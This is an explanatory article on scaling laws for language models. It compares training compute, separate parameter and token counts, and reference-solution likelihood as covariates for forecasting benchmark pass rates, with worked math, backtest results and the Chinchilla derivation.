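# Training compute, parameters and tokens, or reference-solution likelihood as covariates in scaling laws

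## What a scaling law is fitted to and what it predicts

In language model research, a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the measured results of models trained with little compute, then extend to predict the result of a model trained with much more. Because developers cannot train a very large model ten different ways and keep the best, they train a series of small models by one recipe, measure how quality changes with scale, and use the trend to predict the quality of a much larger model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this practice. Extensive tuning was not feasible at GPT-4's size, so the company built methods that behave predictably across scales and forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that such forecasts could also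 help safety work by showing in advance the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities.

The early laws predicted loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss fell smoothly as models grew, along trends that in some cases spanned more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But few users care about loss itself, and lower loss does not reliably bring better performance on tasks. More recent work therefore tries to predict benchmark scores, and researchers must choose which measured quantity to predict them from. That quantity, plotted on the horizontal axis, is the law's covariate. Researchers fit the law by estimating its coefficients. Many papers call these coefficients parameters, which is confusing because the model's trainable weights are also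 called parameters.

### The power-law form

The usual form is a power law with a constant added:

y = E + A·x^(−a)

Here y is an error and x is the covariate. The exponent a sets how steeply the error falls as x grows. The prefactor A sets the height of the curve, but its value depends on the units of x, so it means little on its own. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large x gets. When y is loss, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) describes E as the unpredictability of language itself.

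If E = 0, a = 0.3 and the covariate is training compute, ten times the compute multiplies y by 10^(−0.3), or almost exactly one half. Exponents for loss are usually much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues estimated about 0.05 for compute, with no irreducible term. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the loss by only 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

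When E is positive, only the part of the error above E shrinks. If E = 1 and a = 0.3, an error of 3 falls to 2 after one tenfold step, then to 1.5, then to 1.25. If E = 0 and a = 0.176, the error also falls from 3 to 2 in the first step, but it reaches 0.89 two steps later. A forecaster who saw only the first two points could not tell these laws apart.

On log-log axes, y − E plotted against x gives a straight line with slope −a. Extending a line fitted to a few small models may not be enough to predict the results of larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

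### Parameters, tokens and compute

The scale of a training run comes down to a few numbers. N is the number of parameters in the model. D is the number of training tokens, the word pieces that the model reads during training. C is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary sums and products of computer arithmetic). They obey an approximate relation:

C ≈ 6ND

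Kaplan and colleagues got the 6 by counting operations per token. The forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, takes about 2N operations, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N. For 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the relation gives 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP. This is the most compute used to train any model in Pythia, an open family of language models. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast that model's scores from Pythia models trained with less compute.

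The estimate 6ND omits some training compute, including the part that grows with the length of the text the model attends to. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the card for one model in the open Delphi ladder, lists 6.70 billion parameters, 6.96 billion tokens and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. For this model, 6ND gives 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and the 7 percent difference is barely visible on a logarithmic axis.

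More importantly, C doesn't show how compute is split between parameters (N) and tokens (D). A model with 6 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens has the same C as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, but the two may not perform equally well. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest error for a given C.

### The probability of a worked solution

The training plan specifies the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C. Another possible covariate is the probability that the trained model assigns to a correct answer written by someone else.

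A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The probability of a fixed text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Suppose a solution consists of the three tokens "x", "=" and "7", and the model, given the problem, assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 in turn. The probability of the whole solution is 0.08. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-likelihood of the solution is −0.693 − 0.223 − 1.609, or about −2.53. Papers usually reverse the sign, so that 0 means certainty and larger numbers mean lower probability.

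Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.84 per token, and loss is this quantity averaged over a large body of text. The logarithm is also needed in practice, because a 200-token solution at 0.84 per token has a probability of about 10^(−73), which is awkward to plot and which a computer can easily round to zero.

Many benchmarks supply each problem with a correct worked solution, called a reference solution. The reference likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to these solutions.

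### Pass-at-k

Most of the benchmarks at issue are generative, meaning that the model writes out a solution and a program marks it right or wrong. Because the model samples its output at random, it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass-at-k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, and it can rise sharply with k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported that Codex, a model fine-tuned on computer code, solved 28.8 percent of their programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

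The obvious way to measure pass-at-k is to draw k samples for each problem and count the problems with at least one success. Chen and colleagues found that this can have high variance. They instead draw a larger number n of samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass-at-k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of different groups of k that one can pick from n. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct sample. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them come entirely from the 8 failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.49, but Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is biased (it comes out too low on average). The unbiased estimator has its own cost. It needs at least k samples per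 problem, as Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note, so measuring pass-at-10,000 directly means drawing 10,000 attempts at every problem.

A benchmark's pass-at-k is an average over its problems, and it has to be computed for each problem before averaging. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves one on 90 percent of attempts and the other on 1 percent. Given ten attempts at each, the model almost certainly solves the first and has about a 10 percent chance of solving the second, so pass-at-10 is about 0.55. Averaging the success rates first gives 45.5 percent, and ten attempts at that rate would wrongly put pass-at-10 at 0.998.

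### Why the laws predict a logarithm

The laws predict −log(pass-at-k) rather than pass-at-k itself. This value is 0 when the model always succeeds and grows without limit as the pass rate approaches zero. Taking the negative log turns a rising score between 0 and 1 into a falling error of the kind a power law describes.

The shape of the data gives another reason. Benchmark scores often climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, observe that a plain power law for accuracy can bend in only one direction, whereas a power law for the negative logarithm of accuracy produces the S-shape. The effect is visible with E = 0 and an error that halves at each tenfold step:

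| Training compute (relative) | −log(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 87% |

On this scale, an irreducible error E limits the maximum score. If E = 0.1, no amount of compute raises the pass rate above about 90 percent. Krajewski and colleagues leave E out of their main law because they assume that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly, though they acknowledge that mislabeled questions can make this assumption false. Schaeffer and colleagues include E and let it vary with k.

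Papers also differ on when to take the logarithm. Schaeffer and colleagues average the pass rates over problems and then take the log. OpenAI, in its GPT-4 forecasts, took the log for each problem and then averaged. For the two-problem benchmark above, at one attempt each, averaging first gives 0.79 and taking logs first gives 2.36. Hard problems dominate the average when logs are taken first, and a problem that a model never solves would make it infinite. OpenAI therefore included only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once.

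### Checking a forecast

A forecast about an untrained model can't be checked until the model is trained, so analysts use backtests to test a scaling law on models that already exist. The analyst picks a trained model that used a lot of compute as the target, fits the law only to models under a lower compute cap, extends the curve to the target, and compares the prediction with the target's actual score. Repeating this with higher caps shows how close the fitted models' compute must be to the target's for the forecast to be accurate.

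Schaeffer and colleagues report the result as a relative error, the gap between predicted and actual −log(pass-at-k) divided by the actual value. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a comparison of more than 1,000 fitted laws that uses a similar measure, applied to loss. The same relative error in −log(pass-at-k) corresponds to a larger proportional error in the pass rate when the true pass rate is lower. If the true rate is 50 percent, a prediction of −log(pass-at-k) that is 10 percent too high corresponds to a pass rate of 47 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, the same error gives 0.63 percent, which understates the pass rate by more than a third.

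A scaling law's prediction error is hard to interpret without the extrapolation distance, which is the gap in training compute between the target model and the model in the fit trained with the most compute. This distance is two orders of magnitude from a fit capped at 2.16 × 10^20 FLOP to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and four for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. The Marin Community forecast the loss of its largest Delphi run to within 0.2 percent using 300 times less compute, a distance of about two and a half orders of magnitude.

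The Marin and OpenAI forecasts also differ from backtests because both groups committed to their predictions before the target had finished training. A backtest is weaker evidence because the analyst can already see the target's result when choosing the form of the law.

People who call a scaling law good may mean any of three things. The first is close in-range fit, meaning that the law passes near the models it was fitted to. Adding coefficients nearly always improves this. The second is coefficient stability, meaning that the coefficients change little when models trained with more compute are added to the fit. For example, an exponent that stays near 0.30 as the compute cap rises is stable, unlike one that moves from 0.15 to 0.22 to 0.30. The third is forecast accuracy, meaning low error on a target not used in the fitting. A backtest measures this accuracy, which matters most to a forecaster.

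van Adrichem and colleagues give a stark case of how little the fitted points can say about the target. They fitted an S-shaped curve with two coefficients to the two smallest models in a family called Qwen2.5, on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Scores near zero left the curve almost unconstrained, and it predicted close to 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which in fact scored 12 percent. Steady coefficients are no guarantee either, since a curve can settle early into the wrong shape.

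### Forecasting in two stages

When small models score near zero on a hard benchmark, their scores show no trend to extrapolate, but their losses and likelihoods may still be improving. On the Delphi ladder, benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP while the underlying probabilities steadily improve. A two-stage forecast uses this improvement by first predicting a loss or likelihood from scale, then predicting the benchmark score from that loss or likelihood.

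*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) predicts accuracy on multiple-choice tasks in two steps. It predicts each task's loss from parameters (N) and training tokens (D), then uses a second curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and by 4.2 for one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D missed by more than 30 points. However, errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. On two of the tasks, the predicted loss was too high, which made the predicted accuracy too low.

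Krajewski and colleagues think this compounding is a reason to avoid the method, and report that their one-step law extrapolates better. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues tested their law under conditions where predicting loss first helps less. They fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the scores already contained signal, and they extrapolated to models that used at most 6.7 times as much training compute as the largest run in the fit.

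### The rival covariates

A scaling law's covariate can be training compute, parameters and tokens taken separately, or reference-solution likelihood. Compute is a single number that the budget fixes before training begins, and OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts used no other covariate. Models trained with equal compute can differ in quality depending on how the developer split it between parameters and tokens, so a law that uses both numbers should fit a mixed collection of models more closely. Reference likelihood measures what a model has learned rather than the resources used to train it. Schaeffer and colleagues, who fitted all three laws to the same models, claim much steadier coefficients for it on grade-school math. However, nobody can measure it directly on a model that does not yet exist.

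## The case for training compute alone

A developer knows a model's training compute (C) as soon as it has set a budget, before it has decided how many parameters the model will have. A law that uses compute alone therefore asks little of the forecaster. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as

−log(pass-at-k) = E + A·C^(−α)

and estimate three coefficients (E, A and α) for each value of k. OpenAI and Krajewski and colleagues leave out E, so they estimate only two. A law that takes parameters and tokens separately has five. The saving matters because every data point is a trained model, or a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), and public model families offer few of them. Schaeffer and colleagues chose Pythia partly because families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 either had too few checkpoints to pin down five coefficients or did not disclose how many tokens each model had read.

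A compute law also predicts the score directly from the budget, which avoids the compounding errors of a two-stage forecast. Krajewski and colleagues add that it is often unclear which intermediate quantity to predict. The probability of the correct option is an obvious candidate on a multiple-choice test, but there is no equally obvious one for a programming problem, where any code that passes the tests counts as correct.

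### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate

This kind of forecast goes back to the GPT-4 report of March 2023. Besides the model's loss, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on HumanEval, the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex. The models in the fit had used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the forecast covered three orders of magnitude. The law had no irreducible error:

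−(average of log pass rate over problems) = A·C^(−α)

OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging, which has a mathematical advantage. If the logarithm for each problem follows a power law with the same exponent but a different prefactor, the average of the logarithms is exactly a power law, whose prefactor is the average of the individual ones. This is not true if the analyst averages the pass rates first.

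Suppose −log(pass rate) starts at 0.2 for an easy problem and 8 for a hard one, and both values halve with each tenfold increase in compute. Their average also halves each time, from 4.1 to 2.05 to 1.025. The average pass rate rises from 41 percent to 46, 54 and then 67 percent. A power law fitted to −log of the first two average pass rates would predict 56 percent for the fourth. This prediction is too low because the easy problem dominates the average pass rate at first and hides the progress on the hard one.

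OpenAI's choice restricted the forecast to problems that small models sometimes solved. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

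This remains the longest forecast of a pass rate from compute alone, and OpenAI made it before it knew the result. But it concerns one model, and nobody outside the company can repeat it. Hu, Liu and colleagues complained in 2023 that OpenAI had not disclosed its method, and the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* still describes it as undisclosed. Excluding hard problems also fits poorly with the forecast's purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement calls predicting future capabilities well in advance "critical for safety", and the capabilities most worth warning about include those that small models never show.

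### Measuring very low pass rates

A pass rate that looks like zero may just be too small to detect with the usual number of samples. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such small rates with PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. They allowed up to 100,000 attempts per problem, enough to detect pass rates of around one in 100,000.

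They also gave a derivation of the power law, which starts from the fact that an answer's negative log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' losses. Assume that one correct answer is much likelier than all the others, so that its probability is roughly the pass rate. Assume also that each token's loss falls as a power of model size (N), with the same exponent for every token and no irreducible part. Adding up the losses gives

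−log(pass rate) = c·N^(−α)

where c is the sum of the tokens' prefactors.

These are strong assumptions. Hu and colleagues themselves note that a problem is likely to have several workable solutions, which is one reason they sample answers instead of computing the pass rate from the probability of a reference solution. The derivation makes the form of the law plausible, but only experiments can show whether it holds.

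The N on this law's horizontal axis is a stand-in for compute. Hu and colleagues gave every model 20 training tokens per parameter, so C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Compute therefore determines model size, and an exponent of α in N becomes α/2 in C.

They trained two series of models on different data, each ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the performance of the largest model in each series from the smaller ones. The plain fit uses one curve for the average pass rate over a whole benchmark. The per-problem fit gives each problem its own curve and averages the predictions, which accounts for the mix of easy and hard problems described above.

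| Benchmark and training data | Actual pass rate | Plain fit | Per-problem fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and general text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and general text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and general text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract reports a deviation of 0.05 percent, which is the per-problem fit in the top row. This is the best of four results, and the same method overshot by 19 percent on Emoji Movie (guessing a film's title from emoji). The per-problem forecasts also use more than scale. The small models solved some problems too rarely to fit a curve, so Hu and colleagues used the models' loss on the reference answers for those problems. The fair test of compute alone is the plain fit, which overshot on HumanEval by 9 percent in one series and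 21 percent in the other. That was a short extrapolation, since a model with 2.4 billion parameters takes only about 2.6 times the compute of one with 1.5 billion at this ratio.

Heavy sampling also revealed tasks that don't follow the power law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must infer a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. On five of them, performance accelerated relative to the power law, so a curve fitted to small models would have underestimated the performance of large ones. On the other three, the smallest models failed even with 100,000 attempts per problem, which left gaps in the curves.

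Hu and colleagues prove that if each step of a multi-step task follows the power law, success at the whole task improves at a slowing rate, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits it, so having several steps would not explain this acceleration. They suggest that the acceleration occurs because a large model contains several internal mechanisms, any of which can solve the task, and one that improves faster takes over as the model grows. A curve built from two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but it had twice as many coefficients, and they call their test of the idea superficial.

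### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested the compute law on many more models and benchmarks. They trained about 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. They fitted the main law to the runs with about 20 tokens per parameter, because earlier work had found that ratio close to compute-optimal. All of these runs used one data mixture (75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematical reasoning), one architecture and one set of rules for choosing the training settings.

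Their law has two coefficients for each benchmark:

−log Q = A·C^(−α)

Q is the pass rate on the two coding benchmarks and accuracy on the others. Guessing on a multiple-choice test still scores well above zero, so for these tests Krajewski and colleagues replace Q with (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), where Q_random is the score expected from guessing. This turns a guessing score into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. If guessing earns 25 percent, a raw score of 70 percent becomes 60 percent.

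The simple law was fitted to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and its forecasts for runs above that range missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks. A "broken" scaling law, a curve with six coefficients whose slope can change at one point, missed by 2.5 points. The simple law's advantage is small, since each law did better on six of the benchmarks, but it uses only two coefficients.

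The simple law's error varied widely across the twelve benchmarks. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, and 1.7 points on HumanEval. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. On LBPP, a harder coding benchmark, the error was only 1.5 points, but scores were so low that this was 13 percent of the true value. The largest proportional errors were therefore on GSM8K and LBPP, two of the three benchmarks that require a model to write out a mathematical solution or a program.

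Krajewski and colleagues also extended the compute law to repeated sampling. For a fixed training budget, they found that −log(pass-at-k) on HumanEval falls roughly as a power of k, and that it falls more steeply for models with more training compute. They therefore added a term for k and a term for the interaction between k and C, which gave the law two more coefficients. When they fitted the extended law to smaller budgets and at most 32 attempts, its predictions for the remaining results were off by 2.8 points on average.

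In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues restored the irreducible error E, which sets a ceiling on accuracy, and refitted the law. The fitted ceiling was 100 percent for seven benchmarks, so E had no effect there. For three others it was between 90 and 95 percent, which they consider meaningful. For WebQS, a question-answering benchmark on which every model scored far below 100 percent, it was 51 percent, which they think is probably wrong. The WebQS forecast was nevertheless off by only 1.3 percent of the true score, against 7.3 percent without E. Part of that gain may come from a different fitting procedure, because the forecast for LBPP also improved although its ceiling stayed at 100 percent. Still, a wrong ceiling evidently has little effect on forecasts of scores well below it.

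### The comparison with two-stage forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues tested whether an intermediate step makes forecasts worse by building two-stage forecasts from their own runs. They predicted the likelihood of the correct answer from compute, then converted it into accuracy with either a straight line or an S-shaped (logistic) curve. They fitted every method only to runs within the same compute cap of 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The table gives the average forecast error on the runs above the cap, both as a share of the true score and in percentage points. The last column gives each curve's root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, on the runs it was fitted to.

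| Method | Forecast error (relative) | Forecast error (points) | In-range error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple power law in compute | 2.0% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Broken power law in compute | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped curve | 6.4% | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The two-stage forecasts had about three times the error of the simple law. Krajewski and colleagues think this is because the conversion to accuracy amplifies any error in the predicted likelihood. As evidence, they say the two-stage laws often fitted the models trained with less compute better but still predicted worse. They show one such case on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, where the two-stage S-curve fitted more closely than the broken power law but extrapolated badly.

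Their averages do not support the word "often". Both two-stage methods fitted the lower-compute models less closely than either compute law did, so their worse forecasts may come partly from poor fit as well as from compounding errors. The broken power law is a clearer example of good fit without good forecasting, because it had the smallest in-range error of the four but still predicted less accurately than the simple law.

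The comparison also appears to leave out GSM8K and HumanEval. Krajewski and colleagues describe the figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the numbers for the two compute laws match the averages over only five multiple-choice tests. The result is good evidence that one-step prediction beats two-step prediction on multiple-choice questions when the target is close. It doesn't show which is better for pass rates on generated solutions, where an intermediate quantity is harder to choose and the compute law itself performed worse.

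### Short distances and a fixed recipe

The main objection to this evidence is that the step is short. Krajewski and colleagues claim a 6.7-fold step, less than one order of magnitude, in the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Even a law with the wrong shape can predict accurately over such a short step.

In the earlier example, one law has an irreducible error of 1 and the other has none, and both pass through errors of 3 and 2. If those errors are values of −log(pass rate), the laws predict pass rates of 21 and 24 percent at 6.7 times the compute of the second point, and 32 and 55 percent at 1,000 times. A test at 6.7 times the compute could easily fail to distinguish the laws, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a much larger model needs to know which is right.

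Krajewski and colleagues repeated the forecasts with other compute caps, some as low as 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/600 of the compute used in their largest run. They counted a forecast as a success if its average relative error was below 10 percent, and estimated for each method the cap at which success became more likely than failure. The simple compute law worked best at low caps, followed closely by the broken power law, while the two-stage methods became reliable only at much higher caps. On most benchmarks, the simple law's error stayed fairly low whatever the cap.

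This is more reassuring than the 6.7-fold test, but less so than a 600-fold forecast would be. Each average covers all the runs above the cap, so lowering the cap adds many targets just beyond it along with the distant ones. The thresholds also differ by task, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that fits below them can be brittle. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the error on a single distant target and found that a compute law gave useful forecasts of GSM8K pass rates only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target.

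The other limitation is the fixed recipe. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter, so C determines both N and D, and the law describes only models trained at that ratio. It predicts the same score for models that split equal compute differently, even if their losses differ. The results also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a collection of web text, the same form of law fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and math stayed near chance. They caution that the exponents may depend on the training recipe, and that later stages such as instruction tuning could change the relationship.

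A developer forecasting its own next model can tolerate most of these limitations because it controls the data, the architecture and the ratio of tokens to parameters, and can keep them the same from the small runs to the large one. An outsider comparing models from several companies has no such control. Even a developer may want to use more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a smaller model trained on more tokens costs less to run. When Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to ratios from 10 to 160, they replaced compute with parameters and tokens as separate covariates.

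## The case for parameters and tokens taken separately

Two models can use the same training compute and still differ in loss, because one is large and trained on few tokens while the other is smaller and trained on many more. The best-known pair is Gopher and Chinchilla, both from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. By the 6ND rule, both runs took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A law with parameters (N) and tokens (D) as separate covariates can give the two models different forecasts, while a law that uses compute alone gives them nearly the same one.

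### The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

Kaplan and colleagues had already proposed a law for loss in both quantities in 2020:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N_c and D_c are fitted constants that set the scale, and the fitted exponents α_N and α_D are about 0.076 and 0.095. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes, and a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16 percent. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. They estimated that the optimal N grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

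Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who built Chinchilla, overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 44 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a simpler law:

L = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ

The size term, A/N^β, is the extra loss from a finite model, and the token term, B/D^γ, is the extra loss from finite training data. Because the terms add, neither resource can fully replace the other. A model with unlimited parameters but fixed data still has a loss of E + B/D^γ. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter.

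Schaeffer and colleagues use the same form for −log(pass-at-k) and let all five coefficients change with k.

### Deriving the compute law

The compute law follows from the Hoffmann law if the developer always splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues derive this for pass rates, generalizing an earlier result for loss.

Write C = cND, where c is about 6, and let y be the error to be predicted. For a fixed budget, choosing N also fixes D at C/(cN), so the part of the error above E depends on N alone:

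y − E = A·N^(−β) + B·(cN/C)^γ

As N grows, the size term falls and the token term rises. The sum is lowest where a small change in N lowers one term by exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β·A/N^β = γ·B/D^γ

At the optimum, then, the size term and the token term stand in the ratio γ to β, whatever the budget. Combining this condition with ND = C/c gives the optimal values:

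N* = (βA/γB)^(1/(β+γ)) · (C/c)^(γ/(β+γ))

D* = (γB/βA)^(1/(β+γ)) · (C/c)^(β/(β+γ))

Putting N* into the size term shows that it falls as C raised to the power −βγ/(β+γ). The token term must fall at the same rate, because the ratio between the two is fixed. Their sum is therefore a single power law in compute:

y = E + C₀·C^(−α), with α = βγ/(β+γ)

The irreducible error carries over unchanged. The prefactor is

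C₀ = (β+γ) · β^(−β/(β+γ)) · γ^(−γ/(β+γ)) · A^(γ/(β+γ)) · B^(β/(β+γ)) · c^α

When β = γ, this reduces to 2√(AB)·c^(β/2). (A remark in the paper on this special case has a stray factor of 1/β, which its own general formula does not produce.)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated exponents for loss of roughly β = 0.34 and γ = 0.28, though later work has questioned how precisely their data determine these values. With these values, the compute exponent α is 0.0952/0.62, or 0.154. It is smaller than either β or γ because extra compute must be split between increasing parameters and increasing tokens. With ten times the compute, the optimal model has 2.8 times the parameters and is trained on 3.5 times the tokens, and the error above E falls by 30 percent.

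This helps explain why Krajewski and colleagues could forecast well from compute alone. All the runs behind their main law had about 20 tokens per parameter, so N and D both grew as the square root of C. With the exponents above, the size term would fall as C^(−0.17) and the token term as C^(−0.14). Their sum is hard to distinguish from a power law over a few orders of magnitude, although it is not exactly one, and at very large scale the token term determines the slope because it falls more slowly.

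Pythia is a much harder case for a compute law. Its models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens. By the end of training, that is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped the most extremely overtrained checkpoints, but the rest still varied widely in their ratio of tokens to parameters. The law in N and D fit the Pythia scores better than the compute law did, though its forecasts for the largest model were not much better.

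### The cost of a different split

The same algebra shows how much a developer loses by choosing another split. Let r be the model's size relative to the optimum for its compute, so that N = r·N* and D = D*/r. The size term is multiplied by r^(−β) and the token term by r^γ. At the optimum these terms make up shares of γ/(β+γ) and β/(β+γ) of the error above E, so that error is multiplied by

Φ(r) = [γ/(β+γ)]·r^(−β) + [β/(β+γ)]·r^γ

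Φ equals 1 when r = 1 and exceeds 1 everywhere else. For a model a tenth of the optimal size, with β = 0.34 and γ = 0.28 as before, the size term contributes 0.452 × 2.19 = 0.99 and the token term 0.548 × 0.525 = 0.29, so Φ is about 1.28. Raising Φ to the power −1/α gives 0.20, so the small model does only as well as an optimally split model trained with a fifth of its compute.

| Model size relative to optimum (r) | Tokens per parameter relative to optimum | Φ | Share of compute an optimal model would need |
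|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.28 | 20% |
| 0.32 | 10 | 1.07 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.02 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 23% |

Near the optimum, Φ is approximately 1 + (βγ/2)·(ln r)², so small departures from it barely raise Φ. A forecaster can safely use compute alone to compare models whose token-to-parameter ratios differ by a factor of four. When the ratios differ a hundredfold, as they do within Pythia, the compute law has an error that more data will not remove.

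Φ multiplies only the error above E, so if E is large, a model with a poor split between parameters and tokens may still score almost as well as one with the optimal split.

### What counts as a parameter

The optimal split depends on β and γ, and estimates of β depend on how researchers count parameters, particularly whether they include the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The table's size depends on the vocabulary and the width of the model but not on the number of layers, so it takes up a much larger share of a small model. Embeddings account for about 16 million of 42 million parameters (39 percent) in the smallest Chinchilla training run and about 1 percent in the largest.

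Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Leaving them out reduces N by a large fraction for small models and a small fraction for large ones, so the same fall in loss is spread over a wider range of N and the fitted β is lower. Since the optimal N grows as C^(γ/(β+γ)), a lower β makes the optimal model size appear to grow faster with compute. Pearce and Song argued that this, together with the small scale of the experiments, explains most of the gap between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann's of about 0.5. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to a related omission, the compute used by the model's final layer (the head), and to two differences in training settings.

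*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of these effects. Including embeddings raised Pearce and Song's estimate of β from 0.135 to 0.366, and including the head raised Porian and colleagues' estimate from 0.072 to 0.152. The paper then refits the Chinchilla data with deliberately distorted parameter counts. Multiplying every count by a constant left β almost unchanged, because the prefactor A absorbed the difference. Adding a constant to every count did change β, which rose from 0.199 to 0.481 as the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million.

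Whether a parameter miscount is proportional across models matters more than how large it is. The published parameter counts for the Chinchilla runs differ by as much as 15.2 percent from the counts implied by the published architectures. Refitting with either set gave much the same coefficients, and an optimum still near 20 tokens per parameter, because the mismatch was roughly proportional across models.

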